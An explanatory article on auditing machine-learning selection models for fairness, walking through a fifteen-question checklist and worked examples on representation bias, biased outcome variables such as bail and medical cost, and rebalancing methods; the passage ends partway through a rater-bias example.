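# A stage-by-stage checklist for auditing the fairness of machine-learning selection models

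## What a selection model is and what the checklist asks

A selection model is a statistical model that scores people so that someone can decide whom to hire, admit or investigate. Employers use such models to screen résumés and score recorded interviews. *Meaningful Standards for Auditing High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence* (Erdman, 2022) reports that colleges use them to mark essays and process transcripts. The models are built with machine learning, which means that a computer works out the scoring rule from past cases. If people decided some of those cases unfairly, the rule may repeat the unfairness. *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias* (Tay, Woo and colleagues) cites the well-known example of a résumé screener at Amazon that favoured men over women.

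An audit is a structured search for faults of this kind. *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* (Hickman et al., 2024) contains a checklist of fifteen questions for such an audit, arranged in the order in which a model is built.

### From past cases to a score

Suppose a firm that runs call centres wants software to score recorded job interviews. Each of its 1,000 incumbents, the agents already in the job as opposed to applicants for it, records answers to a fixed set of interview questions. The firm looks up the rating, from 1 to 5, that each agent's supervisor gave at the last annual review. The interviews supply the predictors, the pieces of information about a person that the model uses to compute the score. The ratings are the outcome variable, which the firm trains the model to predict.

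Software first turns each recording into numbers. The transcript yields counts of words and phrases, the sound yields speaking rate, pitch and pauses, and the picture yields measures of facial expression. In the simplest kind of model, a linear regression, the numbers combine like this:

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ + e

Here y is the supervisor's rating, each x is a predictor, each β is a weight and e is the error left over. Training means finding the weights, usually the ones that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Suppose the firm ends up with three predictors, each in standard deviations from the average, and this rule:

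score = 3.5 + 0.30 × speaking rate + 0.35 × customer-related words − 0.15 × length of pauses

An applicant who speaks one standard deviation faster than average, uses two standard deviations more customer-related words and pauses one standard deviation longer scores 3.5 + 0.30 + 0.70 − 0.15 = 4.35. This score is an estimate of the rating a supervisor would give the applicant. If the firm sets a cut-off of 4.0 and invites everyone above it to a second interview, this applicant is invited.

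In practice, a few minutes of video can yield more predictors than the firm has agents, and ordinary regression then has no unique solution. Machine-learning methods can still produce weights, and they include safeguards against overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the data that will not recur in new people. Many methods can also model curved relationships and interactions between predictors. Tay and colleagues give the example of a high-pitched voice that predicts extraversion only when the person also speaks loudly.

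Because of overfitting, the firm cannot judge the model by how well it fits the agents it was trained on, so it has to hold some agents back. In a worked example about loans, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) divides 1,000 people into a training sample of 600, a group of 100 for comparing candidate models, and a test sample of 300. The call-centre firm can divide its agents the same way. Nobody may look at the results for the test sample until the model is finished, or the model will look more accurate than it is. The firm then checks how closely scores and ratings agree in the test sample, for instance with a correlation.

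Computer scientists call the outcome variable the "ground truth", an unfortunate name for what, in the call centre, is one supervisor's opinion. Tay and colleagues warn that the ground truth is simply the data that someone gave the model to predict, and that a model trained on fallible data will make fallible predictions.

The firm might build all this itself, but it could also buy the model. The company that builds it is then the vendor, and the firm, which uses it to decide, is the deployer. Interview scoring has drawn research of its own: Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, used automated video interviews as their case study. (Affective computing is the branch of computer science that tries to read emotion and personality from behaviour.)

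### Why the questions follow the life cycle

Suresh and Guttag, two computer scientists at MIT, tell a story about two co-workers with seemingly similar problems. A medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks from hospital records and finds that it misses more cases in women than in men. She suspects that the records include too few women who had heart attacks, so she adds more and retrains the model, and its performance for women improves. Her co-worker trains a model to pick lab technicians from résumés, using ratings by human assessors as the outcome variable. His model is much less likely to predict that women are suitable. He also adds many more women, but this changes nothing because the problem is in the ratings, which stand in for actual qualification and let the model discriminate by gender.

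People would probably say of both models that "the data is biased". That diagnosis helps neither co-worker, since the first needs more data and the second needs a different outcome variable. Suresh and Guttag therefore sort the sources of harm by the point at which each one enters. They began with six, in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019):

- Historical bias: the data record the world correctly, but the world contains a pattern that a model should not carry forward.
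- Representation bias: the data contain too few people of some kind, and the model works badly for them.
- Measurement bias: the predictors or the outcome variable are poor stand-ins for what matters, or poorer stand-ins for one group than for another.
- Aggregation bias: one model serves groups that need different ones.
- Evaluation bias: the test sample or the measure of accuracy does not suit the way people will use the model.
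- Deployment bias: people use or interpret the model in inappropriate ways.

The 2021 version has a seventh, learning bias, for modelling choices that widen the gaps in performance between groups.

Psychologists approached the problem with about a century of practice in checking whether tests of people are sound. Landers and Behrend (2023), in *Auditing the AI auditors*, drew on that practice for an audit framework with twelve components. As Erdman describes it, some components concern the model itself: how it was created, how it processes data and what it predicts. Others concern how people use it, whom the decisions affect and why. The rest concern the cultural setting, respect for the people affected, and the scientific integrity of the research vendors offer to support their claims. Landers and Behrend want internal auditors to apply the framework during development and independent outsiders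 to apply it afterwards. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP, 2024), the American professional body for psychologists who study work, points employers to both the framework and its own testing guidelines in its statement on AI.

Tay, Hickman and colleagues focused more narrowly on what it means for a trained model to measure people with bias, and where that bias starts. They trace it to the data or to the training. In the data, four things may not be equivalent across groups: the outcome variable, the trait as a particular platform captures it, the behaviour through which people express the trait, and the software's conversion of behaviour into numbers. In training, the bias comes from how the algorithm uses, weights or transforms the predictors for different groups.

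In their systematic 2024 review, Hickman and colleagues brought together work from organisational research, computer science and data science. They compared definitions of algorithmic bias with one another and with United States and European law on personnel selection, and examined which methods for reducing bias are both effective and legal. They organised the findings into four stages: generating the training data, training the model, testing it and deploying it. Suresh and Guttag's sources fit these stages fairly well. Historical, representation and measurement bias belong to the first stage, aggregation and learning bias to the second, evaluation bias to the third and deployment bias to the fourth. Such a synthesis shows where researchers have found or expected problems, but not whether auditors who work through the list end up with fairer models.

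### Measuring a gap between groups

Several of the questions call for a number, and three simple measures do most of the work. The first is the standardized group difference, d, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within groups:

d = (mean of group A − mean of group B) / standard deviation within groups

Suppose 500 people apply to the call centre, 300 from group A and 200 from group B. Group A's scores average 3.6 and group B's average 3.4, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. Then d = (3.6 − 3.4) / 0.5 = 0.4. Dividing by the standard deviation lets an auditor compare gaps measured on different scales, such as a five-point rating and a hundred-point test.

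A selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the firm selects. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, about 64 of the 300 applicants from group A (21%) and 23 of the 200 from group B (11.5%) pass a cut-off of 4.0, so the impact ratio is about 0.54. Auditors call a substantial difference in selection rates between groups adverse impact. They often flag it when the ratio is below 0.8, a rule of thumb with some recognition in American employment law.

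The two kinds of measure can point in different directions. Suppose the firm is short of staff and lowers the cut-off to 3.0:

| Cut-off | d | Selection rate, group A | Selection rate, group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0.4 | 21% | 11.5% | 0.54 |
| 3.0 | 0.4 | 88% | 79% | 0.89 |

Both rows have the same model, applicants and scores, and changing only the cut-off removes the flag for adverse impact. A vendor can therefore report d for a sample of people, but cannot promise an impact ratio without knowing how selective the deployer will be.

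### When a gap counts as bias

Whether an auditor who finds d = 0.4 has found bias depends partly on who is using the word. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that "algorithmic bias" has become shorthand for many problems at every step from the first framing of a task to the model's use in the world.

Psychologists who build tests treat a group difference as a reason to look for bias, not as bias in itself. This is the position of their professional standards, chiefly SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), their main guidelines for hiring, which the American Psychological Association approved as an official statement. Tay and colleagues draw on the same standards to separate four meanings of fairness: equal outcomes for groups, equitable treatment during the assessment, comparable access to whatever the assessment measures, and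 the absence of measurement and predictive bias. Measurement bias is systematic error in a predictor, outcome or score for members of one group, and predictive bias is systematic over- or underprediction of their later outcome.

Equal outcomes are kept separate from the rest because groups sometimes do differ on the thing measured. Women, on average, describe themselves as more extraverted, more agreeable and more neurotic than men do, so a model that accurately predicted self-reported extraversion would give women higher scores on average. Tay and colleagues call a trained model biased if people from different groups with the same outcome get systematically different scores, or if its predictions are more accurate for one group than for another.

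A model can therefore be biased even when there is no gap between the groups' average scores. Tay and colleagues describe a case in which the errors cancel out. In a call centre, for example, the model might score the best agents in group B too low and the worst agents in group B too high, while scoring group A correctly. Both groups have the same average, so d is zero, but a firm with a high cut-off would turn away good people from group B.

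Much of computer science takes a different approach. One common criterion there is demographic parity, which requires that predictions be uncorrelated with a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. By that criterion, the gap is itself the bias. Not all computer scientists agree. Suresh and Guttag's 2019 survey of definitions also includes equality of opportunity, which requires that truly qualified people have the same chance of a positive prediction whatever their group, and individual fairness, which requires that similar people be treated similarly. They suggest that group-independent predictions might make sense in hiring but would be inappropriate in medicine, where sex and race can help explain a patient's symptoms.

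The psychologists' usage is more informative for an audit because it makes the auditor ask where a gap came from, but it depends on the outcome variable being fair. If supervisors mark group B down by 0.2 points for no good reason and the model reproduces this faithfully, scores and ratings will agree in both groups, and comparing them will not reveal the problem. A test of demographic parity would detect the gap. It would also detect a gap if group A simply had more experience of the work, so the auditor could not tell from the result alone what to fix. A gap may also be free of measurement error and still be objectionable. Tay and colleagues accept this, and say that if selecting on some trait shuts out one group, the employer should scrutinise the choice of trait separately from whether the model measures it well.

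### The fifteen questions

The checklist therefore has separate places for measuring a gap and for finding out whether error produced it. The wording in the table is a plain-language paraphrase of Hickman and colleagues, and neighbouring questions are not always sharply separated.

| Stage | Question | Concept it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the training data | 1. Do the people in the training sample resemble the people whom the model will score? | Representativeness |
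| | 2. Does the outcome variable reflect performance equally well for every group? | Measurement bias in the outcome |
| | 3. Do the predictors capture the same thing, equally well, for every group? | Measurement bias in the predictors |
| | 4. Do groups differ on the predictors, and does the job justify using those that differ? | Group differences and job relevance |
| Training the model | 5. Do the developers optimise accuracy alone, or also a smaller gap between groups? | The training objective |
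| | 6. Does the model use a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, to score people? | Disparate treatment: treating a person differently because of such a characteristic |
| | 7. Can other predictors stand in for a protected characteristic? | Proxies |
| | 8. Does one set of weights suit every group? | Bias from training |
| Testing the model | 9. Do the people in the test sample resemble the people whom the model will score? | Representativeness of the test |
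| | 10. Did the testers collect the test sample after training, as will happen with real applicants? | Lagged test sample |
| | 11. How far do average scores and selection rates differ between groups? | Group difference and adverse impact |
| | 12. Are the scores about as accurate for each group, with no systematic over- or underprediction? | Equal accuracy and predictive bias |
| Deploying the model | 13. Do scores and selection rates in live use match the test results? | Monitoring |
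| | 14. Have the applicants, the job or the conditions changed since training? | Emergent bias: bias that appears after deployment because of such changes |
| | 15. Do the people who decide use the scores in the same way for everyone, and for the intended purpose? | Consistency of use |

The questions require different kinds of evidence. Question 10 requires only two dates. Questions 11 and 12 require statistics on a reasonable number of people from each group, and question 12 also requires data on how those people later performed. Question 5 is about a choice that somebody made and may never have written down. No single party has all the answers. If the call-centre firm bought its model, the vendor knows how the model was trained, but only the firm can see whether its recruiters let some applicants through with scores below the cut-off and reject others.

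## Whether the training sample represents the people to be scored

The first question on the checklist is whether the people in the training sample resemble the people the model will score. Such a sample is usually called "representative", a word with at least three meanings. It can mean that each group makes up the same share of the sample as of the future applicants, that every group appears in equal numbers, or that the sample contains enough people from each group to show how the predictors work in that group, whatever its share.

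Suppose that 90% of applicants for a job come from group A and 10% from group B, and that the firm wants at least 100 people from each group in its training sample. With 100 people and one predictor, it can estimate to within about 0.2 the slope, which is how many standard deviations the outcome rises when the predictor rises by one standard deviation. With 20 people, the margin of error is nearly 0.5, about as large as the slope of a very good predictor.

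| Training sample | Matches the applicants? | Equal numbers? | Enough from group B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 from A, 100 from B | Yes | No | Yes |
| 180 from A, 20 from B | Yes | No | No |
| 500 from A, 500 from B | No | Yes | Yes |
| 20 from A, 20 from B | No | Yes | No |

A vendor can truthfully call a sample representative when it contains too few people from group B to be useful. Hickman and colleagues cite work on interview scoring in which models may be less accurate for minority groups even when the sample matches their share of the population. No single sample size is enough for every model, since a model with more predictors needs more people. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vendor pymetrics built each of its hiring models from at least 50 current employees in the role. In a sample of 50, a group that makes up a tenth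 of the sample has only five people.

### Why a small share might harm a group

The usual worry is representation bias: a model trained mostly on group A will work badly for group B. The argument has four premises.

1. Group B makes up a small part of the training sample.
2. Training minimises error over the whole sample, so a pattern that holds for most people counts for more than a pattern that holds for a few.
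3. The predictors relate to the outcome differently in group B.
4. One set of weights serves both groups.

If all four are true, the weights will suit group A better than group B. An auditor can check the first by counting, and the second describes how most training works. The fourth is close to a legal requirement in American hiring. Hickman and colleagues regard separate models for each group as disparate treatment, though they note that some legal scholars disagree.

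That leaves the third premise. If speaking rate predicts supervisors' ratings equally well in both groups, a sample of 900 people from group A and 100 from group B gives the same rule as a sample of 500 from each, apart from chance. Hickman and colleagues conclude that representation bias is then no concern. This is probably a little too strong, since they also warn that if group B is small and has lower outcomes, the model may be worse at telling good performers from poor ones in that group, presumably because it has few good ones to learn from.

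When the third premise holds, applying one model to everyone produces what Suresh and Guttag call aggregation bias. In an example from Hickman and colleagues, commitment to an employer may predict quitting less well among women than among men.

The arithmetic is simple when there is one predictor and the two groups have the same averages and the same spread. Let the slope be 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. Ordinary regression then gives a pooled slope that is the average of the two, weighted by group size:

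90/10 mix: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.47

50/50 mix: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35

For an applicant one standard deviation above the mean on the predictor, the errors are:

| Mix in training | Pooled slope | Error for group A | Error for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 0.47 | 0.03 too low | 0.27 too high |
| 50/50 | 0.35 | 0.15 too low | 0.15 too high |

Balancing the sample spreads the error more evenly between the groups but does not remove it. The two errors add up to 0.30 in both rows because that is the difference between the slopes. If 90% of applicants still come from group A, balancing also raises the average error at this point on the predictor from 0.054 to 0.15. A firm that balances its sample should therefore know that it is giving up some overall accuracy to make accuracy more equal between the groups.

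Under-representation does not always put a group at a disadvantage. In this example, the model overrates the high scorers in group B, who gain from the mistake. It underrates the group's low scorers, but a selective firm would have rejected most of them anyway. If the slopes are reversed, 0.2 in group A and 0.5 in group B, the pooled slope at 90/10 is 0.23. The model then underrates the best applicants from group B by 0.27, and a firm with a high cut-off rejects people it should have hired.

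### Do predictors work differently across groups?

Psychologists have argued about the third premise since the 1960s. The standard test fits one regression to both groups:

Y = β₀ + β₁X + β₂M + β₃XM + e

Y is the outcome, X is the test score, and M is 1 for members of the minority group and 0 for everyone else. If β₂ is not zero, the groups have different intercepts, so among people with an average test score, one group does better than the other. If β₃ is not zero, the slopes differ and the third premise is true.

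Studies have traditionally found that slope differences are rare. *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing* (Aguinis and Culpepper, 2024) summarises the older studies of college admissions. Most found small differences in intercepts and none in slopes, and the tests predicted slightly better grades for Black students than those students earned. In employment, *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research* (Berry and Zhao, 2015) concluded that cognitive ability tests still overpredict the job performance of African Americans.

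The main challenge concerns the standard statistical test, which tended to miss real slope differences and to report intercept differences that do not exist in a very large simulation by Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010). A simple calculation reproduces the first problem. With 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, a true slope difference of 0.15 would fail to reach statistical significance about two times in three. Past studies that found no difference are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, at least where the minority samples were small.

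Aguinis and Culpepper then tried a different method on College Board data for students who entered 176 American colleges between 2006 and 2008. They compared 29,734 Black with 304,372 White students in 247 entering cohorts, and 35,681 Latinx with 308,818 White students in 264. The predictor combined high-school grades with three sections of the SAT, and the outcome was the first-year college grade average. For each cohort they fitted three equations: one for both groups together, one with a separate intercept for each group, and one with separate intercepts and slopes. The equation with separate slopes fitted best in all 511 comparisons, on a measure of fit that penalises extra terms.

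This result is striking but hard to interpret. The measure shows which equation fits best but not how large the slope differences are. The unanimity is also odd, because the cohorts averaged about 120 Black students each, few enough that chance should sometimes have favoured a simpler equation unless the differences were large. The outcome was college grades, which may behave differently from job performance.

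Hickman and colleagues also cite a 2015 article by Christopher Berry as a challenge to the traditional view. It conflicts less with Berry and Zhao's conclusion than it seems to, since a test can overpredict a group's performance on average and still have a different slope in that group. *Underprediction of performance for US minorities using cognitive ability measures* reports a clear counterexample in employment, from 972 workers at a garment manufacturer whose performance the researchers could measure objectively. Ability predicted performance better for Black than for White employees, so a common cut-off would underpredict the performance of Black applicants. For Hispanic applicants, whether tests underpredict or overpredict performance seems to depend on statistical corrections. Berry and colleagues found in 2020 that tests often underpredict it, but Sackett, Zhang and Berry later found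 overprediction after making different assumptions about how selection had distorted the data.

Aguinis and Culpepper also explain how slopes can come to differ. The slope that a firm observes in a group is roughly

observed slope = true slope × reliability + effect of omitted variables

where reliability is the share of the variation in a predictor that is real and not measurement error. Suppose that the true slope is 0.5 in both groups and nothing important is missing. If the predictor has a reliability of 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B, the observed slopes are 0.45 and 0.30. The trait matters equally in both groups, but the predictor captures it less well in group B.

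Most of the evidence that slopes are similar across groups comes from professionally developed ability tests. There is no comparable evidence for the word counts and pauses that machine-learning software extracts from video, and the software may well work better for some speakers than for others. An auditor should probably not assume that the slopes are similar or that they differ, and should ask the vendor for each group's slope and its margin of error.

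### Rebalancing the sample

Developers can change the mix of groups in the training sample in four ways. They can collect more cases from the smaller group, repeat its existing cases (oversampling), drop cases from the larger group (undersampling), or give the smaller group's cases more weight in training (reweighing). Hickman and colleagues consider all four legal, since none requires an applicant's group as an input for scoring. They expect the strongest effects where slopes differ between groups, and the worst results from undersampling, because it discards data.

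The earlier example, with slopes of 0.5 and 0.2 and a sample of 900 and 100, shows how much this matters. The last column gives the standard error, the typical distance between an estimated slope and its long-run average.

| Method | People in training | Average slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 900 from A, 100 from B | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Collect 800 more from B | 900 from A, 900 from B | 0.35 | 0.02 |
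| Repeat each B case until it appears nine times | 900 from A, 100 from B | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Give each B case a weight of nine | 900 from A, 100 from B | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Drop 800 from A | 100 from A, 100 from B | 0.35 | 0.07 |

Every method gives the same compromise of 0.35, but undersampling leaves three times as much uncertainty as collecting new cases. Repeating cases and reweighing them are equivalent here, and neither adds information about group B. Software that counts the copies as new people will report more confidence than the data support. Some forms of oversampling generate artificial people instead, but these are also based only on the 100 real ones.

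New cases can also help a model account for the cause of a difference between groups, which the other methods cannot do as well. Suppose the slope is lower in group B because more of its members work nights, when the calls are different. A flexible model with shift as an input can learn separate slopes for days and nights instead of a compromise between the groups, but it needs enough people on each shift. Adding people from group B would supply them. This may be why the medical researcher in Suresh and Guttag's story succeeded by adding women to her heart-attack data.

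The direct solution would be a separate set of weights for each group. Hickman and colleagues report that this can improve accuracy and reduce adverse impact, but since they think it illegal for selection, they suggest keeping it for other purposes, such as retaining staff. (Developers can also resample to shrink a gap in the outcome variable, which is a separate aim.)

### People whose outcomes nobody knows

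None of these methods can add people the firm never observed. The call-centre firm has ratings only for agents it hired who stayed long enough for an annual review. Even if these agents have the same mix of groups as the applicants, they differ in having had training and practice, and in having passed a selection process that most applicants will fail.

Selection narrows the range of people in the data, which psychologists call range restriction. If a predictor correlates 0.5 with performance among all applicants, and the firm hires only the top half on that predictor, the correlation among those hired falls to about 0.33. Range restriction is also one reason the argument about group differences in how well tests predict has gone on for so long. Roth, Le and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Validity for Cognitive Ability Tests in Employment and Educational Settings*, asked whether the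 apparent differences were "not much more than range restriction".

Selection can also distort a model's estimates of which predictors matter. If recruiters used to reject slow speakers who lacked an excellent reference from a previous employer, the slow speakers they hired would be unusually good and might do as well on the job as the fast speakers. A model trained on these incumbents would give speaking rate little weight, even though it may matter among applicants in general. Similarly, if recruiters demanded more of group B, the members of group B in the data are exceptional, and the model may score the rest of the group too high.

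Outcomes exist only for people who were selected, which economists call the selective labels problem. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) describes a severe case at a large American company that rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés and hired about one in ten of those it interviewed. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had a job performance rating.

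Some vendors get around this by training the model to predict whether a recruiter would interview the applicant, which gives every applicant an outcome. Others predict hiring but count everyone who had no interview as a failure. Li and colleagues reject both methods because a recruiter's decision doesn't show whether that decision was a good one, and they cite research that found such models more biased against racial minorities. If a vendor says it trained on "all applicants", an auditor should ask where the outcomes for the rejected applicants came from.

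*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, by the economist Bo Cowgill, argues that a model can remove the bias in past decisions only if those decisions were inconsistent enough. Plausibly, erratic recruiters sometimes let through people they would usually reject, and the model can learn from how those people did. In a field experiment on white-collar hiring, the candidates a model selected were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer. Those hired were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The gains came from the kinds of candidates that past recruiters had judged inconsistently and with bias.

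### Choosing people in order to learn about them

A firm can deliberately interview some unfamiliar candidates rather than rely on its recruiters' mistakes to provide useful data. Li and colleagues tested what would happen if a firm did this, using 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science between January 2016 and April 2019. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants and under 5% of hires.

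They trained a conventional model on the 2,617 people whom the company had interviewed before 2018. It predicted whether the company would hire an applicant after an interview. They then applied it to the 39,947 applications from 2018 and 2019. A second model started from the same predictions and added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

Suppose two applicants each have a predicted chance of 0.20. The first resembles many people in the training sample and has an uncertainty of 0.02, so the score is about 0.24. The second has an unusual background and an uncertainty of 0.10, which raises the score to about 0.40 and probably leads to an interview. As the model sees more people of that kind, the uncertainty shrinks, and so does the bonus it adds to the score. Li and colleagues updated both models after every 100 applicants, so the conventional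 model also learned from new outcomes, but it never chose anyone in order to learn more.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Both models chose better than the recruiters by the company's standard. The conventional model cut the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic by more than half, while the exploring model more than doubled it. Li and colleagues also tried the conventional model with a quota that kept interviewees in proportion to applicants, and the estimated share hired fell to about 10%. They attribute the drop to the quota's rigidity, because it fixed the number from each group in every batch of 100 applicants, however good the batch was.

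The exploring model behind the 24.3% figure used race, ethnicity and gender both to predict and to calculate the bonus, which an employer could not do under Hickman and colleagues' reading of the law. The version without this information is the relevant one for an audit. Of the applicants it chose to interview, 14% were Black or Hispanic, still a larger share than the recruiters chose, and the estimated share hired was only slightly lower than with the full model.

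The study was also retrospective, so when a model chose someone the company had never interviewed, Li and colleagues had to estimate the result from similar people who had been interviewed. This works only if recruiters knew nothing useful that was missing from the data. There is some support for that assumption, because the company assigned résumés to screeners at random, and people who got past strict screeners did no better than people who got past lenient ones. The result is still an estimate from one company, and being hired doesn't show that someone is good at the job.

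Neither model visibly learned much over the 16 months of the test. The evidence that the exploring model learns faster comes from a simulation in which Black applicants became steadily stronger during 2018. It detected the change much sooner than the conventional model, which had selected too few Black applicants for interviews to detect it. When Li and colleagues simulated a decline in the quality of applicants from a minority group, the exploring model selected far fewer of them, so it does not guarantee representation.

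### Better data or better advice

A firm that cannot get a better sample might instead tell its engineers about the problem and hope they correct for it. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches in an experiment with about 400 machine-learning engineers. Most were students or graduates on a university bootcamp, and the rest were freelancers. Each had to build a model to predict mathematics scores from the kind of biographical information found on a job application, then apply it to 20,000 new people.

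The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The first received training data with realistic gaps in who was included, and the second received data without those gaps. The third and fourth received the data with gaps and a short reminder that algorithms can be biased, and the fourth also received a plain-language paper on how to correct for a selective sample. Because all 20,000 people had taken the same standardised test, Cowgill and colleagues could check the predictions against real scores. They also altered only the gender in some records to see whether the prediction changed.

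Biased predictions came mostly from biased training data. About a third of the benefit of better data arose because engineers who had it worked longer and responded more to financial incentives. Women, members of minorities and people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias did not write less biased models than other engineers. But men's errors tended to resemble other men's, so averaging a man's model with a woman's gave better predictions than averaging two men's.

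The experiment is unusually relevant to the first question on the checklist because the outcome was an objective test. Supervisors' opinions could not have caused the fault, which lay in who was in the sample. The experiment does not show that including equal numbers from each group would have had the same effect, because the better data removed the selection problem rather than simply balancing the groups.

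Advice helped less. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic, but had little effect on bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most did not understand it, and their models were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

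## Whether the outcome the model learns to predict is fair

The engineers in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment had scores on an objective test to predict. Most employers have only supervisors' ratings, promotion records or past hiring decisions. Whichever one a firm chooses becomes the outcome variable, which training treats as correct. Training will usually give a small weight to a predictor that is full of errors, but it can't correct errors in the outcome, because it measures the model's errors against that outcome. The second question on the checklist is therefore whether the outcome reflects performance equally well for every group.

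Ratings that are merely erratic make a model less accurate without favouring anyone in particular. Errors that lean against one group are more serious. An outcome can put a group at a disadvantage in three ways:

- Poor proxy: the outcome measures something other than what the firm cares about. The call-centre firm might use length of service in place of performance, but agents who lose their childcare may leave early however good they are.
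- Biased raters: the firm has chosen the right thing to measure, but the people who record it mark down members of one group.
- Unequal opportunity: the record is accurate, but one group had fewer chances to learn the work.

Almost everyone would call an outcome measure biased if it relies on biased ratings or on a proxy that is less accurate for one group than another. People disagree about whether a measure is biased if it accurately reflects unequal opportunity.

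### Bail and arrest in place of reoffending

COMPAS is a set of tools that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica released COMPAS scores and criminal records from Broward County, Florida. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), these data may be the most widely used in research on algorithmic fairness.

Hickman and colleagues report that some of this research has used release on bail as the outcome variable instead of reoffending. Release depends partly on money, since a defendant who cannot pay may stay in jail, so a model trained on it would partly learn to predict who is poor. The paper they cite, *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), describes a slightly different mistake, which is that researchers often call "granted bail" the favourable decision even though many defendants cannot afford the bail a judge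 sets.

Bail decisions also depend on who makes them. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend and decide whether to grant them bail. On average, respondents granted bail to 18.9% of the defendants they thought extremely likely to reoffend, but individual respondents' rates ranged from 0% to 76.5%.

*A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) explains that the standard outcome in this research is a new arrest within two years. This is closer to reoffending but still a proxy. If the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents are more likely to be caught for the same behaviour. Bao and colleagues cite evidence that arrest rates for violent offences also vary with race, so counting only violent crime may not solve the problem. Counting every arrest creates another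 difficulty. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) gives the example of a defendant who is unlikely to commit a violent crime but very likely to be arrested for possessing drugs.

The records can also be wrong because of simple data-processing mistakes. ProPublica mistakenly applied a two-year cut-off only to people who had not reoffended, which made the rate of reoffending in the data too high. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts that the data contain no reliable ground truth and uses them only to compare a new method with an older one. That seems reasonable, but the comparison provides little evidence about which method would treat defendants more fairly.

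### Cost in place of illness

In health care, researchers have been able to compare a proxy directly with what it stood for. American health systems use commercial models to find patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used model at a large academic hospital. They had the model's inputs and scores, along with later medical records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. For its programme, the hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile.

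The model predicted each patient's medical costs without using race, and it was fair by that standard. At the median score, Black patients had later medical costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of illnesses, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year, so a model that predicted cost correctly was bound to underrate how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty made care harder to get, and that distrust and doctors' prejudices also contributed to the lower costs.

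They then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the outcome. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Outcome in training | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
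| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models identified expensive patients and ill patients reasonably well, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to reject total cost as the outcome to predict. But the share of Black patients in the group was nearly twice as high with one choice of outcome as with another.

The study's best-known figure is larger, but it comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients just above the programme's threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two were equally ill, which raised the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute this rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. But the simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which would not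 be available to any model in advance, so the retrained models are a better guide to what a new outcome can achieve.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried an outcome that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure, since people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. Even the model trained on illness may therefore have selected too few Black patients.

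### Raters who mark a group down

In hiring, the outcome a model learns to predict is often somebody's opinion. Hickman and colleagues cite research in which assessors' evaluations varied with a person's race, gender, attractiveness and accent. They distinguish these biases from general errors like the halo effect, in which one good impression raises every rating a person receives. If the halo effect is equally strong in every group, it makes the ratings less accurate but does not create a gap between groups.

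Suppose that groups A and B perform equally well at the call centre, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Supervisors rate group A correctly but mark everyone in group B down by 0.3 standard deviations. The firm trains a model that reproduces these ratings perfectly and uses it on applicants who also perform equally well in both groups. With a cut-off at 0.5:

Group A: share above 0.5 = 30.9%

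Group B: share whose true performance is above 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, which is 21.2%

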